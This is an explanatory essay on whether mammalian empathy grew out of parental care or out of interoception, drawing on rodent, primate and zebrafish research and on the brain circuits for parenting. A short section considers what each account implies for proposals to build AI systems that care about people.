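# Parental care and interoception as origins of mammalian empathy, and what they imply for building caring AI

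## What empathy is, and the two accounts of its origin

Empathy is the capacity to register what another individual feels and to respond to it. Psychologists first studied it in people. Over the past two decades, neuroscientists have also looked for it in mice and rats, because in those animals they can measure stress hormones, silence particular cells and see how behaviour changes. Two accounts compete to explain how mammals evolved it. According to the first, brain circuits that evolved for feeding and protecting helpless young later came to respond to other individuals in need. According to the second, animals register the states of others with the same machinery they use to sense and regulate their own internal state, which they must do to stay alive. Each account has inspired a proposal for building machines that care about people.

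But the word "empathy" covers several things, and the two accounts do not always explain the same one. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no agreed definition. The nearest thing to a consensus, which it takes from a 2021 review, is that empathy means understanding, feeling and sharing what someone else feels while distinguishing self from other. Newen and colleagues think this definition is too narrow, because people can seem to empathise without sharing the feeling. For example, Peter is furious about an injustice that Anne believes he has imagined, and she feels sorry for him but isn't angry. Similarly, an anaesthetist sees that a patient dreads the injection and calms him without feeling dread herself. Newen and colleagues therefore rate species on five separate dimensions. For the question of origins, it is enough to name the parts of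 empathy separately.

### A mouse and a person beside an injured companion

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, injected melittin, the main pain-causing peptide in bee venom, into the nape of a mouse's neck, where the mouse cannot lick itself. They then put it in a box with a cagemate, which sniffed it and spent much of the next fifteen minutes tending it. Of this care, 72% was allogrooming (one animal grooming another, here over the head and body) and 28% was licking aimed at the sore spot. When the researchers added a local anaesthetic to the injection, the cagemate groomed and licked less, so much of the care was a response to the pain. For a human example, imagine two friends hiking. He falls and breaks an ankle, and she is standing next to him.

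*Emotional contagion* is taking on another's emotional state without necessarily knowing that it began with them. The hiker's heart pounds at her friend's scream before she has worked out what happened. Similarly, *The emergence of human prosociality* (2014) reports that newborns cry when they hear another infant cry, but not when they hear equally loud noises or recordings of their own crying. Geng and colleagues measured corticosterone, a stress hormone, in the mice and found that the two animals' levels were strongly correlated after half an hour together. But grooming alone could have produced this correlation, since more grooming also went with lower corticosterone in both animals. A drug experiment provides stronger evidence. When the researchers gave the observer a compound that blocks a receptor involved in starting the stress response, it groomed and licked its cagemate less.

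*Affective empathy* is feeling a state that matches or answers another's state, because of theirs. A stricter version, which *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025) takes from the researchers de Vignemont and Singer, has four conditions:

- one is in an emotional state;
- it resembles the other's state;
- observing or imagining the other's state brought it on;
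- one knows that the other is its source.

The hiker meets all four if her stomach turns at the sight of the ankle and she knows whose ankle it is. Nobody knows whether the mouse meets the last one. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (2023) recommends staying agnostic about whether rodents, which show contagion, are also capable of empathy. Geng and colleagues go further and describe their mice as sharing feelings in the sense of affective empathy. Their data don't settle the question, because a mouse that licks the sore spot has located an injury on another body but may not know that the distress it feels belongs to that body.

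*Cognitive empathy* is knowing or inferring what another feels, with or without feeling anything oneself. The hiker notices that her friend has gone pale and quiet and concludes that he is frightened. The anaesthetist has cognitive empathy too. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) gives another example, a chess player who works out what an opponent wants in order to stop him getting it.

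*Empathic concern* is a feeling directed at another's welfare that motivates helping them. Batson, a social psychologist, calls it "feeling for" somebody, and he doubts that it requires "feeling as" they feel. If the fall knocked the friend unconscious, he would have no feelings for the hiker to share, but the hiker would still be desperately concerned. The primatologist Frans de Waal, replying to Batson, held that empathy centers on making the other's situation partly one's own and is almost always about self and other at once. Batson's case shows that concern can occur without a matching feeling, but not that a creature with no feelings of its own to draw on could be concerned, because the hiker may be imagining how the ankle will hurt when the friend wakes. Batson allows that imagining oneself in the other's place can be a step toward concern. Much of the dispute between the two accounts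 of origin depends on how often people need that step.

*Personal distress* is one's own discomfort at another's suffering, which one can relieve by leaving as well as by helping. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* (2007) points out that it need not match what the other feels, as when a hiker panics at a friend's pain. Contagion can turn into personal distress. *The multiple facets of empathy* (2017) argues that an animal that cannot tell whose distress it has caught can neither attribute the feeling to the other nor regulate it. To distinguish personal distress from concern, experimenters give the animal a chance to escape. *Why help others?* (2023) describes an experiment in which rats could open the door of a tube holding a cagemate, and some could also escape into a dark chamber. The rats with an escape route took longer to open the door. That fits personal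 distress, though rats like dark places anyway, and these rats did still open the door.

Geng and colleagues' experiment with mice raises the same doubt. Observers that could see, hear and smell an injured mouse through a divider, but not touch it, ended up with more of the stress hormone corticosterone than observers that could groom it. So grooming may serve to relieve the observer's own stress. The researchers also ruled out simple fatigue as the reason grooming tailed off after the first five minutes, because an observer that then met a second injured cagemate groomed it for about as long as the first.

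A mouse in a small box has little to do besides comfort a cagemate. Le Moëne and Larsson (2024), in *Social Avoidance of Mice in Pain in Naturalistic Conditions*, let groups of five mice live for several days in an enclosure with an open area and burrows, and then gave two mice in each group a painful injection in the neck. Healthy mice sniffed the injured ones less than they sniffed each other. Le Moëne and Larsson had predicted that healthy mice would groom the injured ones more, but they groomed them neither more nor less, and did not rest against them less. Geng and colleagues, however, placed a cagemate that was in pain at one end of a three-chamber box and an unhurt one at the other, and found that observers spent more time near the one in pain. The experiments differ in too many ways (the irritant, the space, mostly male mice against mostly female ones) to say which difference matters.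 But they do establish that how often mice comfort each other in a box is a poor guide to how often they do so when they can go elsewhere.

Last, *prosocial behaviour* is action that benefits another, whatever its motive. The mouse's grooming counts if it soothes the cagemate, and so does the hiker's splint, even if she only wants the screaming to stop. In an experiment in *Endogenous opioid receptor system mediates costly altruism in the human brain* (2024), volunteers could give up money to reduce the electric shocks another person seemed to be getting, and they were generally willing to pay. We know from this that they helped, but not which of the feelings above made them do it.

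### How a body keeps itself going

The account that starts from the body relies on *interoception*, the sensing and representation of the body's internal state, including heartbeat, breathing, temperature, hunger and pain. Interoception informs an animal about the body it has to keep alive.

*Homeostasis* is keeping internal variables within livable limits. A person's core temperature sits near 37°C. When it drops, she shivers and the blood vessels in her skin narrow; when it climbs, she sweats. Both responses correct an error that has already occurred. *Allostasis* is keeping those variables within limits by anticipating needs. The pancreas begins to release insulin at the taste of food, before any sugar reaches the blood. Stress hormones also free energy for an effort the animal has not yet made.

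This is why the corticosterone result matters to the bodily account. An uninjured mouse's metabolism shifts because a cagemate is in pain, preparing its body for trouble that so far affects only the cagemate. But the bodily account requires the observer to sense this change in its own body, and Geng and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

A handful of brain regions come up again and again in the experiments:

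- The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, controls hunger, temperature and hormone release. At its front lies the medial preoptic area (MPOA), on which parental behaviour depends. Other hypothalamic cells make oxytocin and vasopressin, two related hormones that also act as signals within the brain and influence social behaviour.
- The ventral tegmental area (VTA), in the midbrain, sends dopamine to the nucleus accumbens and other targets. Together the two make actions rewarding, so that the animal repeats them.
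- The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, responds to threats and to other emotionally important events.
- The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex are two cortical regions active both when one is in pain and when one sees another in pain.

The volunteers in the shock experiment showed activity in both cortical regions and in the amygdala as they watched. Cox, Kearns and colleagues (2022), in *The role of the anterior insula during targeted helping behavior*, suppressed the anterior insula in rats and found that the animals did not keep helping a distressed companion. Empathy should not be attributed to any one of these regions. Newen and colleagues review the human imaging work and find different networks for affective and cognitive empathy, and different ones again when researchers divide empathy into three types instead of two.

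### The two accounts

According to the parental-care account, the capacity to be moved by another's need first evolved because it led mammals to care for their offspring. Mammals that ignored a cold or hungry pup left fewer descendants, so selection favored brain circuits that make signs of helplessness compelling and caring for young rewarding. Those circuits then began to respond to other relatives, mates, companions and strangers. Batson defends a version of this account for humans, arguing that human nurturing is more flexible and forward-looking than the parental instincts of most other mammals, and that people extend it well beyond their own children, even to pets. If the account is right, comforting an adult should use some of the same brain circuits as caring for young.

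The interoceptive account holds that empathy began with creatures sensing their own bodies. A creature that can die has to represent its own condition and predict what will disturb it. It can then use the same abilities to understand others, using its own pain system to recognize their pain. The perception-action model, the theory that perceiving another's state automatically activates one's own representations of that state, describes one way this could happen. If this account is right, the better a creature can feel its own body, the better it should be able to feel for others, and damage to regions such as the anterior insula should harm both abilities.

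Geng and colleagues' findings in mice fit either account. The researchers traced the grooming to a circuit running from vasopressin cells in the hypothalamus to the central amygdala and then to the VTA. If empathy grew out of parental care, we would expect a route like this from the hypothalamus to the reward system. But the same cells carry the observer's stress, which matches the other mouse's, and this suits the interoceptive account. Geng and colleagues suggest that an animal's anxiety for another may recruit the circuits of its own anxiety. They don't report testing whether these cells also act when a mouse tends pups.

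### Origin, development and mechanism

"Where does empathy come from?" is more than one question. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued in 1961 that a behaviour has proximate causes, which operate inside the living animal, and ultimate causes, which lie in the history of selection. Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions: how a behaviour works, how it develops in the individual, how it contributes to survival, and how it evolved from earlier forms. The first two concern proximate causes and the last two ultimate causes.

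A mouse's development, as well as the neurons that currently drive its behaviour, can help explain why it grooms an injured cagemate. In *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, Sun, Hong and Wu (2026) stressed male mice and then allowed some of them physical contact with a partner, including grooming. Those mice later groomed other stressed mice more than did mice that had met their partner only through a mesh. Females showed no such effect. Previous experience of giving comfort made no difference, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the basic behaviour is largely innate and that experience adjusts its strength. Upbringing can also impair helping. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* (2026) reports lasting impairment in mice that grew up alone.

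An evolutionary explanation of grooming the injured has to cover what the behavior evolved from and why animals that did it left more descendants. This requires comparing species and weighing the behavior's benefits and drawbacks, because no experiment on a single species can show this by itself.

The parental-care account mainly explains evolutionary history, and the interoceptive account mainly explains mechanism, so to that extent both can be true. Selection could have built a circuit for tending pups, and that circuit could work today through the caregiver's own stress. The evolutionary question also has two parts, as de Waal noted in his reply to Batson. He found the parental origin convincing, but said that it explains where the machinery came from and not why animals went on using it for unrelated adults, which still requires some survival advantage. Batson answered that the wider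 use required only that nothing selected strongly against it, a much weaker condition, and the two men were in effect answering different questions.

The two accounts conflict over whether concern for another requires a self that can suffer. It does under the interoceptive account, but under the parental-care account it is enough that signs of need trigger the right response.

### What the accounts would have to show about AI

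Circuit copying is the proposal to give AI the innate reactions that produce human social motives. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton have argued for different versions of it. Hinton's version is modeled on a mother's care for her baby.

The vulnerability route is the proposal to give AI a self that can be damaged and must be maintained, so that harm matters to it. Its main proponents are the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues Kingson Man and Leonardo Christov-Moore. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable describes a system that would treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. Crable also quotes Damasio's demand that an empathic AI act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

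Evolutionary history alone gives little support to either proposal. An engineer who wants to copy a circuit needs to know how it works now, not what it first evolved to do. Evidence would favour circuit copying if it showed that a fairly small set of innate reactions produces concern, that researchers can specify the inputs and outputs of those reactions, and that they still produce concern without a body at risk. Support for the vulnerability proposal would require evidence that an animal's stake in its own body is necessary for concern, and that feeling another's harm leads to helping more reliably than to walking away. Even then, what mammals need in order to care may not be what a machine would need.

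Geng and colleagues' experiment gives some support to both accounts. Damping the observer's own stress response reduced its care, as the vulnerability route would predict. But when the researchers activated the amygdala cells directly with light, mice of both sexes groomed cagemates that weren't hurt. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy the circuit, because it didn't need a suffering companion to trigger it. It is also a little worrying, because the mice groomed their cagemates without necessarily feeling concern for them.

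## How care for young may have spread to others

Mammals are born needing milk, and most also need warmth and protection. Balshine's *Patterns of parental care in vertebrates* reports that lactation is probably older than the last common ancestor of living mammals, since the main milk-protein genes occur in all three living lineages. Producing milk can take a great deal of a mother's energy. A hooded seal nurses for four days without eating and gives her pup about 8 kg of milk a day, and the pup doubles its weight in that time. Because young mammals depend on this care, selection favored parents who could detect need and found it hard to ignore. Detecting need would not have been enough, since predators are also good at detecting helpless young.

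A mother may respond to another animal's young, or even to an injured adult, because she has no direct way of telling who carries her genes. She responds to cues such as a cry, a smell or a small body lying outside the nest, and other animals can produce similar cues. Let p be the probability that a pup is hers, B what she gains by tending it if it is, and C what she loses if it isn't. Tending the pup benefits her on average when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C). If B is 99 times C, she should tend any pup with more than a 1% chance of being hers.

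How readily a mother cares for young that aren't her own depends on how her species lives. A rat raises her pups in a nest, where any pup she finds is very likely her own, and she will also retrieve other rats' pups if an experimenter puts them in front of her. Ewes give birth in flocks, where lambs soon mix. A ewe learns her own lamb's smell within hours of birth and butts other lambs away.

A loose trigger for care explains why an animal might sometimes help an outsider by mistake, but not why natural selection did not remove this tendency. The argument's last step is that in group-living species, such mistakes often help the animal pass on its genes, because a nearby outsider may be a cousin, an ally in fights, or one that will later carry the helper's infant. This would supply the survival advantage that de Waal found missing from Batson's version.

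### From McDougall to Hrdy

In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), William McDougall described a parental instinct and its "tender emotion." He thought the instinct first served a mother's own child, but that any weak or defenseless creature could arouse it, and that it gave rise to generosity and pity. He also traced moral indignation to the anger of a parent whose child is threatened. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt argued in *Love and Hate* (1970) that all friendly bonds between adults grew out of caring for young. His evidence was largely similarities in behavior, such as courting birds feeding each other as they would feed chicks and human lovers using baby talk.

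Batson used McDougall's idea of a parental instinct to explain empathic concern. De Waal put more weight on the signals between mother and infant, because a mother who is upset by her infant's distress will respond to it quickly. These accounts don't explain why humans help so much more widely than other apes, whose mothers are also devoted.

In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that our ancestors began sharing the care of children early, and that this changed infants as well as adults. A chimpanzee mother raises her infant nearly alone, but human mothers have help from fathers, grandmothers, older children and neighbors, a system biologists call cooperative breeding. An infant that depends on several caregivers, any of whom might lose interest, does better if it can read their moods and engage them. On Hrdy's account, selection therefore favored infants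 who began to understand others in their first months, and adults who were ready to look after children who weren't theirs.

### Preston's altruistic response model

The psychologist Stephanie Preston worked out the most detailed version in *The origins of altruism in offspring care* (2013). She limits it to "altruistic responding", in which perceiving another's distress or need motivates someone to help at some sacrifice to themselves. Pulling a child out of a river is a clearer case than setting up a monthly donation after comparing charities. Preston claims that such helping is homologous to the way rodents retrieve their pups, meaning that the two share mechanisms inherited from a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm share bones.

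A rat pup that rolls out of the nest cools quickly and makes ultrasonic cries. Its mother searches for it and carries it back in her mouth. A female who has never given birth usually avoids pups at first, as she avoids other unfamiliar things. But if researchers keep her with pups for about a week, she begins to retrieve them and crouch over them. Males can do this too. This matters to Preston because a response that only new mothers could make would be a poor starting point for helping in general.

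The model's central mechanism is also based on the rat's change of behavior. A pup can trigger avoidance or approach, and each tendency suppresses the other. The hormones of late pregnancy, or days of exposure to pups, make approach more likely. The medial preoptic area (MPOA) reduces avoidance and activates the dopamine system that makes contact with pups rewarding. Preston argues that the same two tendencies compete in people facing an emergency. A bystander who freezes at the edge of a river may be as upset as one who jumps in, but in the one who freezes, avoidance is stronger than approach.

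Preston uses this parallel to predict who will get help and who will give it. Victims should get more help if they are helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate need, and still more if they resemble infants. Helpers should act if they know what to do and can do it in time. A hiker whose friend has broken an ankle would be likely to help, especially if she has splinted one before. She would help him much less if he instead had years of back pain that he didn't complain about and nobody knew how to treat, even if his need were greater.

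Most of these predictions would also follow from weighing costs and benefits, since helping does more good when the need is urgent and the help is likely to succeed. The parental model's more distinctive predictions are that infant-like features increase helping even when need and cost stay the same, and that experience with young makes an animal more helpful to adults. Marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, provide a hint of the second effect. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* (Burkart, 2015) reports that, in a study of 49 marmosets, prosocial behavior increased with rearing experience or age in male helpers but not in female helpers. Groups with more female helpers were less prosocial. Male marmosets do more of the infant care, so the result fits Preston's model, though an effect of age could come from something other than practice.

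The claim that caring for young and helping others are homologous is about neurons, so observing who helps whom cannot establish it. Later researchers found a circuit in mice that is involved in both caring for pups and comforting adults.

### Sharing infants across the primates

Researchers can test Hrdy's argument on living species. If it is right, members of species that share more infant care should help each other more readily in other ways. Primates vary a good deal in how much care they share. According to Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents*, a wild ape mother will not let others hold or carry her baby. In about 20 percent of primate genera, mothers share care and others provide at least a little food, often only by briefly nursing another female's infant. Only marmosets, tamarins and humans combine shared care with extensive feeding by helpers. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*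 (2020) describes adults that hold out food, call the young and wait for them to come and take it. In food-sharing tests, captive marmosets may give away up to 80 percent of what they obtain.

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species: two lemurs, seven New World monkeys, two Old World monkeys, three nonhuman apes and humans. The human groups were made up of 21 kindergarten children in Zurich, aged four to seven. The researchers put a treat on a sliding board outside the cage. An animal could pull the board within reach by a handle, but the puller was then too far from the treat to take it, and the board slid back when the puller let go. For one animal to eat, another had to leave the spot nearest the food, pull the handle and hold on.

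Every group had five test sessions of 70 such trials, and five control sessions with no food on the board to identify animals that pulled for fun. The researchers scored each group on the last two test sessions, when the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling got them nothing. For groups that kept providing food, the researchers added a phase in which a fine mesh blocked all the animals from reaching it. If the animals had been pulling to feed the others, they should now gradually stop.

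Burkart and colleagues then compared how well different features of a species predicted its score. They used the corrected Akaike Information Criterion, which measures how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. The best model has a value of zero in the table, and larger values are worse.

| Predictor | Gap from best model, without humans | With humans |
|---|---|---|
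| Care of infants by others than the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance (how evenly a group shares food) | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split and rejoin | 23.8 | 29.4 |

On this criterion, the relative support for two models is e raised to half the gap between their scores, so a gap of 16 favors infant care over pair bonds by about 3,000 to 1. Larger-brained species were, if anything, less generous. The children also fit the pattern, falling less than one standard deviation from the line the researchers had drawn through the other species.

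The 3,000 to 1 figure overstates the evidence. Aside from humans, all the cooperative breeders in the sample belong to a single family, the callitrichids (marmosets and tamarins), as *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie* (2016) points out. Extensive shared care may have evolved only once in this family, in a common ancestor, along with the family's other unusual traits. Burkart and colleagues used a method that corrects for shared ancestry, but report that the estimated correction was low or zero in most analyses. The regression therefore treated three related monkey species as nearly independent evidence.

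Other experiments have had mixed results, even among cooperative breeders. Cotton-top tamarins and meerkats both share infant care, but *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020) lists them among the species that have failed to show prosocial tendencies. It also lists chimpanzees, which have given positive results in other studies. Small changes in how experimenters present the food can reverse a result, so Burkart and colleagues used one procedure throughout. They concede that their conclusion therefore rests on a single test.

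*Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (2016) recommends looking outside the primates, because cooperative breeding is much more common in other groups of animals. The azure-winged magpie provides some support for a link between cooperative breeding and giving, since it breeds cooperatively and gives food to its companions unasked. But in a comparison across the crow family, colonial nesting mattered as well as cooperative breeding, with effects that differed between the sexes. Birds in a colony put up with close neighbors without necessarily feeding each other's chicks, so tolerance may explain some of the food-giving.

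Tolerance explains prosociality less well among apes. Some researchers argue that self-domestication, or selection against aggression, makes animals more tolerant and therefore more helpful, and bonobos are their main example. But *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm* (2022) reports that bonobos failed Burkart's test and another one.

The board test has a more basic limitation as evidence about the origin of empathy, because it does not measure a response to distress. Burkart and colleagues studied proactive giving, which is unrequested, and checked that begging could not account for it. They distinguish this from reactive helping, which responds to a sign of need, and note that other great apes may well be capable of it. Preston's model is about reactive helping. Chimpanzee mothers guard their infants jealously, yet chimpanzees are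 well known for putting an arm around the loser of a fight. The primate comparison is therefore decent evidence that sharing infant care makes a species more generous, but it has little bearing on whether parental care gave mammals their sensitivity to suffering.

### Fear contagion in zebrafish

Zebrafish scatter their eggs and leave them, and Balshine reports that this complete absence of care is the most common pattern in fishes. If zebrafish catch each other's emotions, emotional contagion can exist without parental care.

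Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*, tested whether fear needs oxytocin to spread between fish. An injured zebrafish releases an alarm substance from its skin, and fish that smell it dart about and then freeze. The researchers put the substance into a shoal's tank while another fish watched from a neighboring tank with separate water. Normal observers froze too. Mutants that lacked oxytocin, or either of its two receptors, did not significantly increase their freezing. After the researchers injected oxytocin into the mutants that could not make it, those fish froze like normal observers.

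A fish that freezes when it sees others freeze could just be imitating them, so the team ran another experiment. Observers watched two videos of the same fish, one showing it swimming calmly and the other showing it in repeated bouts of distress. Then both screens showed it calm. Normal observers preferred the side where the fish had been distressed, and the mutants preferred the other. Akinrinade and colleagues conclude that the fish recognize an emotional state and not just a movement. They suggest that approaching a frightened companion may be prosocial, but say this needs more evidence.

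Reddon and Swaney, in *Fellowship of the fin*, propose an explanation based on self-interest. A frightened fish probably knows something about a nearby predator, so an observer would be safer staying near it. They also suggest that oxytocin works as a "social spotlight" that makes information from others more salient. If so, fish without it might overlook the alarm. Akinrinade and colleagues report a result that counts against the simplest form of this idea, since the mutants turned toward the distressed fish on the screen as much as normal observers did. The mutants may still have given less weight to what they saw.

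The study complicates the parental account. The oxytocin cells that reach the relevant parts of the fish's forebrain sit in the preoptic area, the region that in mammals contains the MPOA. Because zebrafish do not tend their young, the finding suggests that some of this system already served social purposes before parental care made use of it, rather than evolving in mammals for tending pups and later extending to companions. The ancestors of zebrafish could have cared for their young and then stopped, but the rarity of care among fishes makes this less likely. Fish and mammals may also have evolved fear contagion independently, using a hormone that all vertebrates have. The similarity of the brain regions involved is evidence against this, but not proof.

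### Other reasons to help

None of the rival evolutionary explanations requires care for others to have begun as parental care. Kin selection is the best established of them. Under the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favors helping a relative when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the two, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the helper. The benefit must therefore be more than twice the cost for a full sibling (r = 1/2) and more than eight times the cost for a first cousin (r = 1/8). A mother's relatedness to her pup is also 1/2, so parental care is itself a case of kin selection. Helping siblings could have evolved under the same rule without maternal care evolving first.

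The two probably worked together. *Social Structure Facilitated the Evolution of Care-giving* (2018) simulated the evolution of care for the sick in four kinds of society. In one, only mothers and infants cared for each other. The others added pair bonds, pair bonds with indirect reciprocity, or cooperative breeding among kin. Only kin-based cooperative breeding favored caregiving. The simulation tested whether care spreads among animals that can already give it effectively, so it doesn't explain where the motive to care came from.

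Reciprocity explains help to unrelated animals that are likely to return it. It predicts that animals will favor particular partners, whereas a response to signs of need should extend to strangers too. *Prosociality in a despotic society* (2023) draws this distinction between selective and generalized preferences, and describes humans as exceptional in how generalized theirs are. Silk and House (2011), in *Evolutionary foundations of human prosocial sentiments*, likewise observe that human cooperation extends beyond close kin and reciprocating partners, and that empathy and concern for others' welfare are part of the motive.

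An animal may also benefit from another's survival without expecting repayment. If two hunters can only bring down large game together, each has a reason to keep the other healthy. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has argued that this kind of interdependence in getting food made humans altruistic. In Burkart and colleagues' comparison, cooperative hunting predicted almost nothing, but the test was weak because only two of the nonhuman species (chimpanzees and capuchins) hunt cooperatively. Other researchers also point to culture, which lets human groups enforce norms of helping on a scale no other primate approaches.

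Cooperative breeding can be partly self-interested. In some species, group members punish those that don't help with the young, which biologists call "pay to stay". *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2017) mentions this alongside kin selection, and credits Hrdy with the reply that helpers still need some kind of prosocial motive, whatever evolutionary pressure produced it. The reply is reasonable, but a helper that only wanted to avoid punishment would also carry the infant. Burkart and her co-workers continue to defend Hrdy's scenario. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) weighs cooperative breeding against upright walking, a better diet and direct selection for helpless babies as the change that set off the others.

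### Which animals help

Marmosets feed their companions, but lion-tailed macaques made no food transfers in the sessions that Burkart and colleagues scored. The need to stay alive cannot by itself explain this difference, because all living things, including bacteria, regulate their internal state. To explain differences between species, the interoceptive account must include something that varies between them, such as how richly a brain represents its own body or how strongly another's distress affects that representation.

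Parental care is also too widespread to explain care for others by itself. Female crocodilians of every species guard their nests and young, and a Nile crocodile carries her hatchlings in her mouth. The male stickleback glues together a nest of plants and defends it. Nobody has shown that either animal comforts an injured adult. Since all mammal mothers care for their young, maternal care can't explain why some mammals help each other more than others do. Shared care might explain the difference, because it varies among mammals and gives them regular practice in looking after young that aren't their own.

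The comparisons suggest an order of events. Catching another's fear is useful to almost any animal that lives in a group and faces predators, and this ability may go back to the common ancestor of fish and mammals. But the fear a fish catches mostly prepares it to save itself. Parental care required a different response, since a mother who fled from her pup's distress would have lost the pup. Care could have turned an existing sensitivity to others' alarm into a reason to approach and help, the change Preston sees in the rat that has spent a week with pups. Nobody has tested this sequence directly. One test would be to compare closely related fishes that do and don't guard their eggs, and see which approach a distressed companion when they would gain no information by doing so.

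## The parenting circuit and its part in comforting adults

If helping adults evolved from caring for young, as Preston argues, some of the neurons that make a mouse tend pups should also make it comfort an adult. To test this, neuroscientists first had to identify the pup-care neurons. They have since mapped many of them, mostly in laboratory mice, where they can record from one type of cell, switch it on or off with light and watch what the animal does.

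The best-known of these cells lie in the medial preoptic area (MPOA). Female rats with damage there stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, though they show no gross problems with movement or perception (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026, *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*). Later experiments found much the same in mice, marmosets and sheep. Jamieson and Kohl describe the MPOA as part of a network spread across the brain, not as a single parenting center. Some cells in this network promote care, and others promote neglect or attack.

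### How a pup's signals reach the MPOA

A mouse first detects a stray pup by its ultrasonic cries and its smell. The cries reach the auditory cortex, and a relay in the thalamus passes information about them to the hypothalamus. The smell travels through the olfactory bulb to the medial amygdala and a neighboring region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), both of which connect to the MPOA. At close range, the adult's vomeronasal organ, a second organ of smell, also detects chemicals, including some from the pup's saliva. Touch signals reach the MPOA separately, through cells in the thalamus that connect directly to its neurons.

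Jamieson and Kohl report that losing one of these senses has little effect on a mother's care, while losing two or more disrupts it badly. In mother mice, a pup's smell and cries together activated the MPOA more than either did alone. A stressed adult doesn't smell or sound like a pup, so if it activates the same neurons, the signal has to reach them some other way.

Hormones change how strongly the circuit responds. Newswise's *Pregnancy rewires the brain for motherhood* describes mouse experiments at the Francis Crick Institute in which estrogen and progesterone acted on a small population of neurons and switched on parental behavior before any pups were born. The mice's responses to pups became stronger and more selective.

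Prolactin, the hormone best known for milk production, also acts on this region and can affect one part of care without the rest. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, researchers removed the prolactin receptor from a group of preoptic cells in eight female mice. As mothers, these mice took longer to retrieve their pups than eight controls did, but they groomed the pups, crouched over them and built nests as usual.

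### Separate paths for grooming and for wanting to reach the pups

In 2014, Wu and colleagues identified a type of MPOA neuron that underlies parental care. These neurons make galanin, a small protein that nerve cells use as a signal. According to *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, many of them were active after mice had behaved maternally. When Wu's team destroyed these neurons, parental behavior broke down in both sexes. When the team activated them with light in virgin males, which normally attack pups, the attacks largely stopped.

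Galanin neurons control actions as different as retrieving a pup, licking it and ignoring a rival. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that separate pools of these neurons handle different parts of this work. Galanin neurons receive direct input from more than 20 brain regions and send signals to about 20, but most individual neurons send their signals mainly to one target.

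The researchers studied three of these pools in detail. One connects to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps organize movements, another to the dopamine-producing VTA, and the third to the medial amygdala. The researchers recorded each pool's activity while mice cared for pups, then used light to switch its connections on or off. To measure how much a mouse wanted to reach the pups, they put a barrier in the cage that it had to climb over.

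| Where the neurons connect | When they were active | Effect of switching them on | Effect of switching them off in virgin females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal gray | Grooming pups | More pup grooming in both sexes; fewer virgin males attacked pups | Less pup grooming |
| VTA | No significant change | More barrier crossings; no change in how the mice treated the pups | Fewer barrier crossings |
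| Medial amygdala | Most parental behavior | Less fighting between males; females investigated a male intruder less | No clear effect on pups or intruders |

The grooming pool probably promotes grooming by silencing cells that would otherwise suppress it. About 90% of galanin neurons are inhibitory, meaning that they quiet the cells they connect to, and in the periaqueductal gray they connect to other inhibitory cells.

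The VTA result is the most important one for the origin of empathy. When the researchers activated this connection in virgin males, the males crossed the barrier more often but still attacked the pups. The connection therefore made a mouse more motivated to reach a pup without determining what it did on arrival. A caring machine modeled on this circuit would need to copy more than the drive to approach.

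Kohl and colleagues also found that about 80% of their virgin females cared for pups, compared with over 90% of mothers and fathers. The hormone experiments might not lead one to expect such a high rate in virgins. Pregnancy strengthens the response, but female laboratory mice don't need it to care for pups, which fits Preston's model even better than the virgin rat's slow change does.

### Prolactin and the path to reward

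Activating the VTA pool made mice work harder to reach pups, yet the pool was nearly inactive in recordings taken while mice cared for pups. Only 4 of 12 mice showed any response, which was weak and occurred when they entered the nest.

Clarkson, Perkinson and colleagues (2026), in *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice*, may have found the missing activity. Interacting with pups specifically activated MPOA neurons that connect to the VTA and respond to prolactin. Virgin females spent more time interacting with pups when the team stimulated these neurons, and new mothers no longer showed their usual increase in contact when the team removed prolactin's action on the neurons. The two teams identified their cells by different markers, galanin in one case and the prolactin receptor in the other, so they may have recorded from partly different populations.

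The experiment also found that stimulating the prolactin-sensitive neurons released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and that inhibiting them blocked the dopamine release that contact with pups normally causes. In a new mother, then, prolactin acts on these MPOA neurons, which drive dopamine release when she is with her pups, and this makes her want to be with them more.

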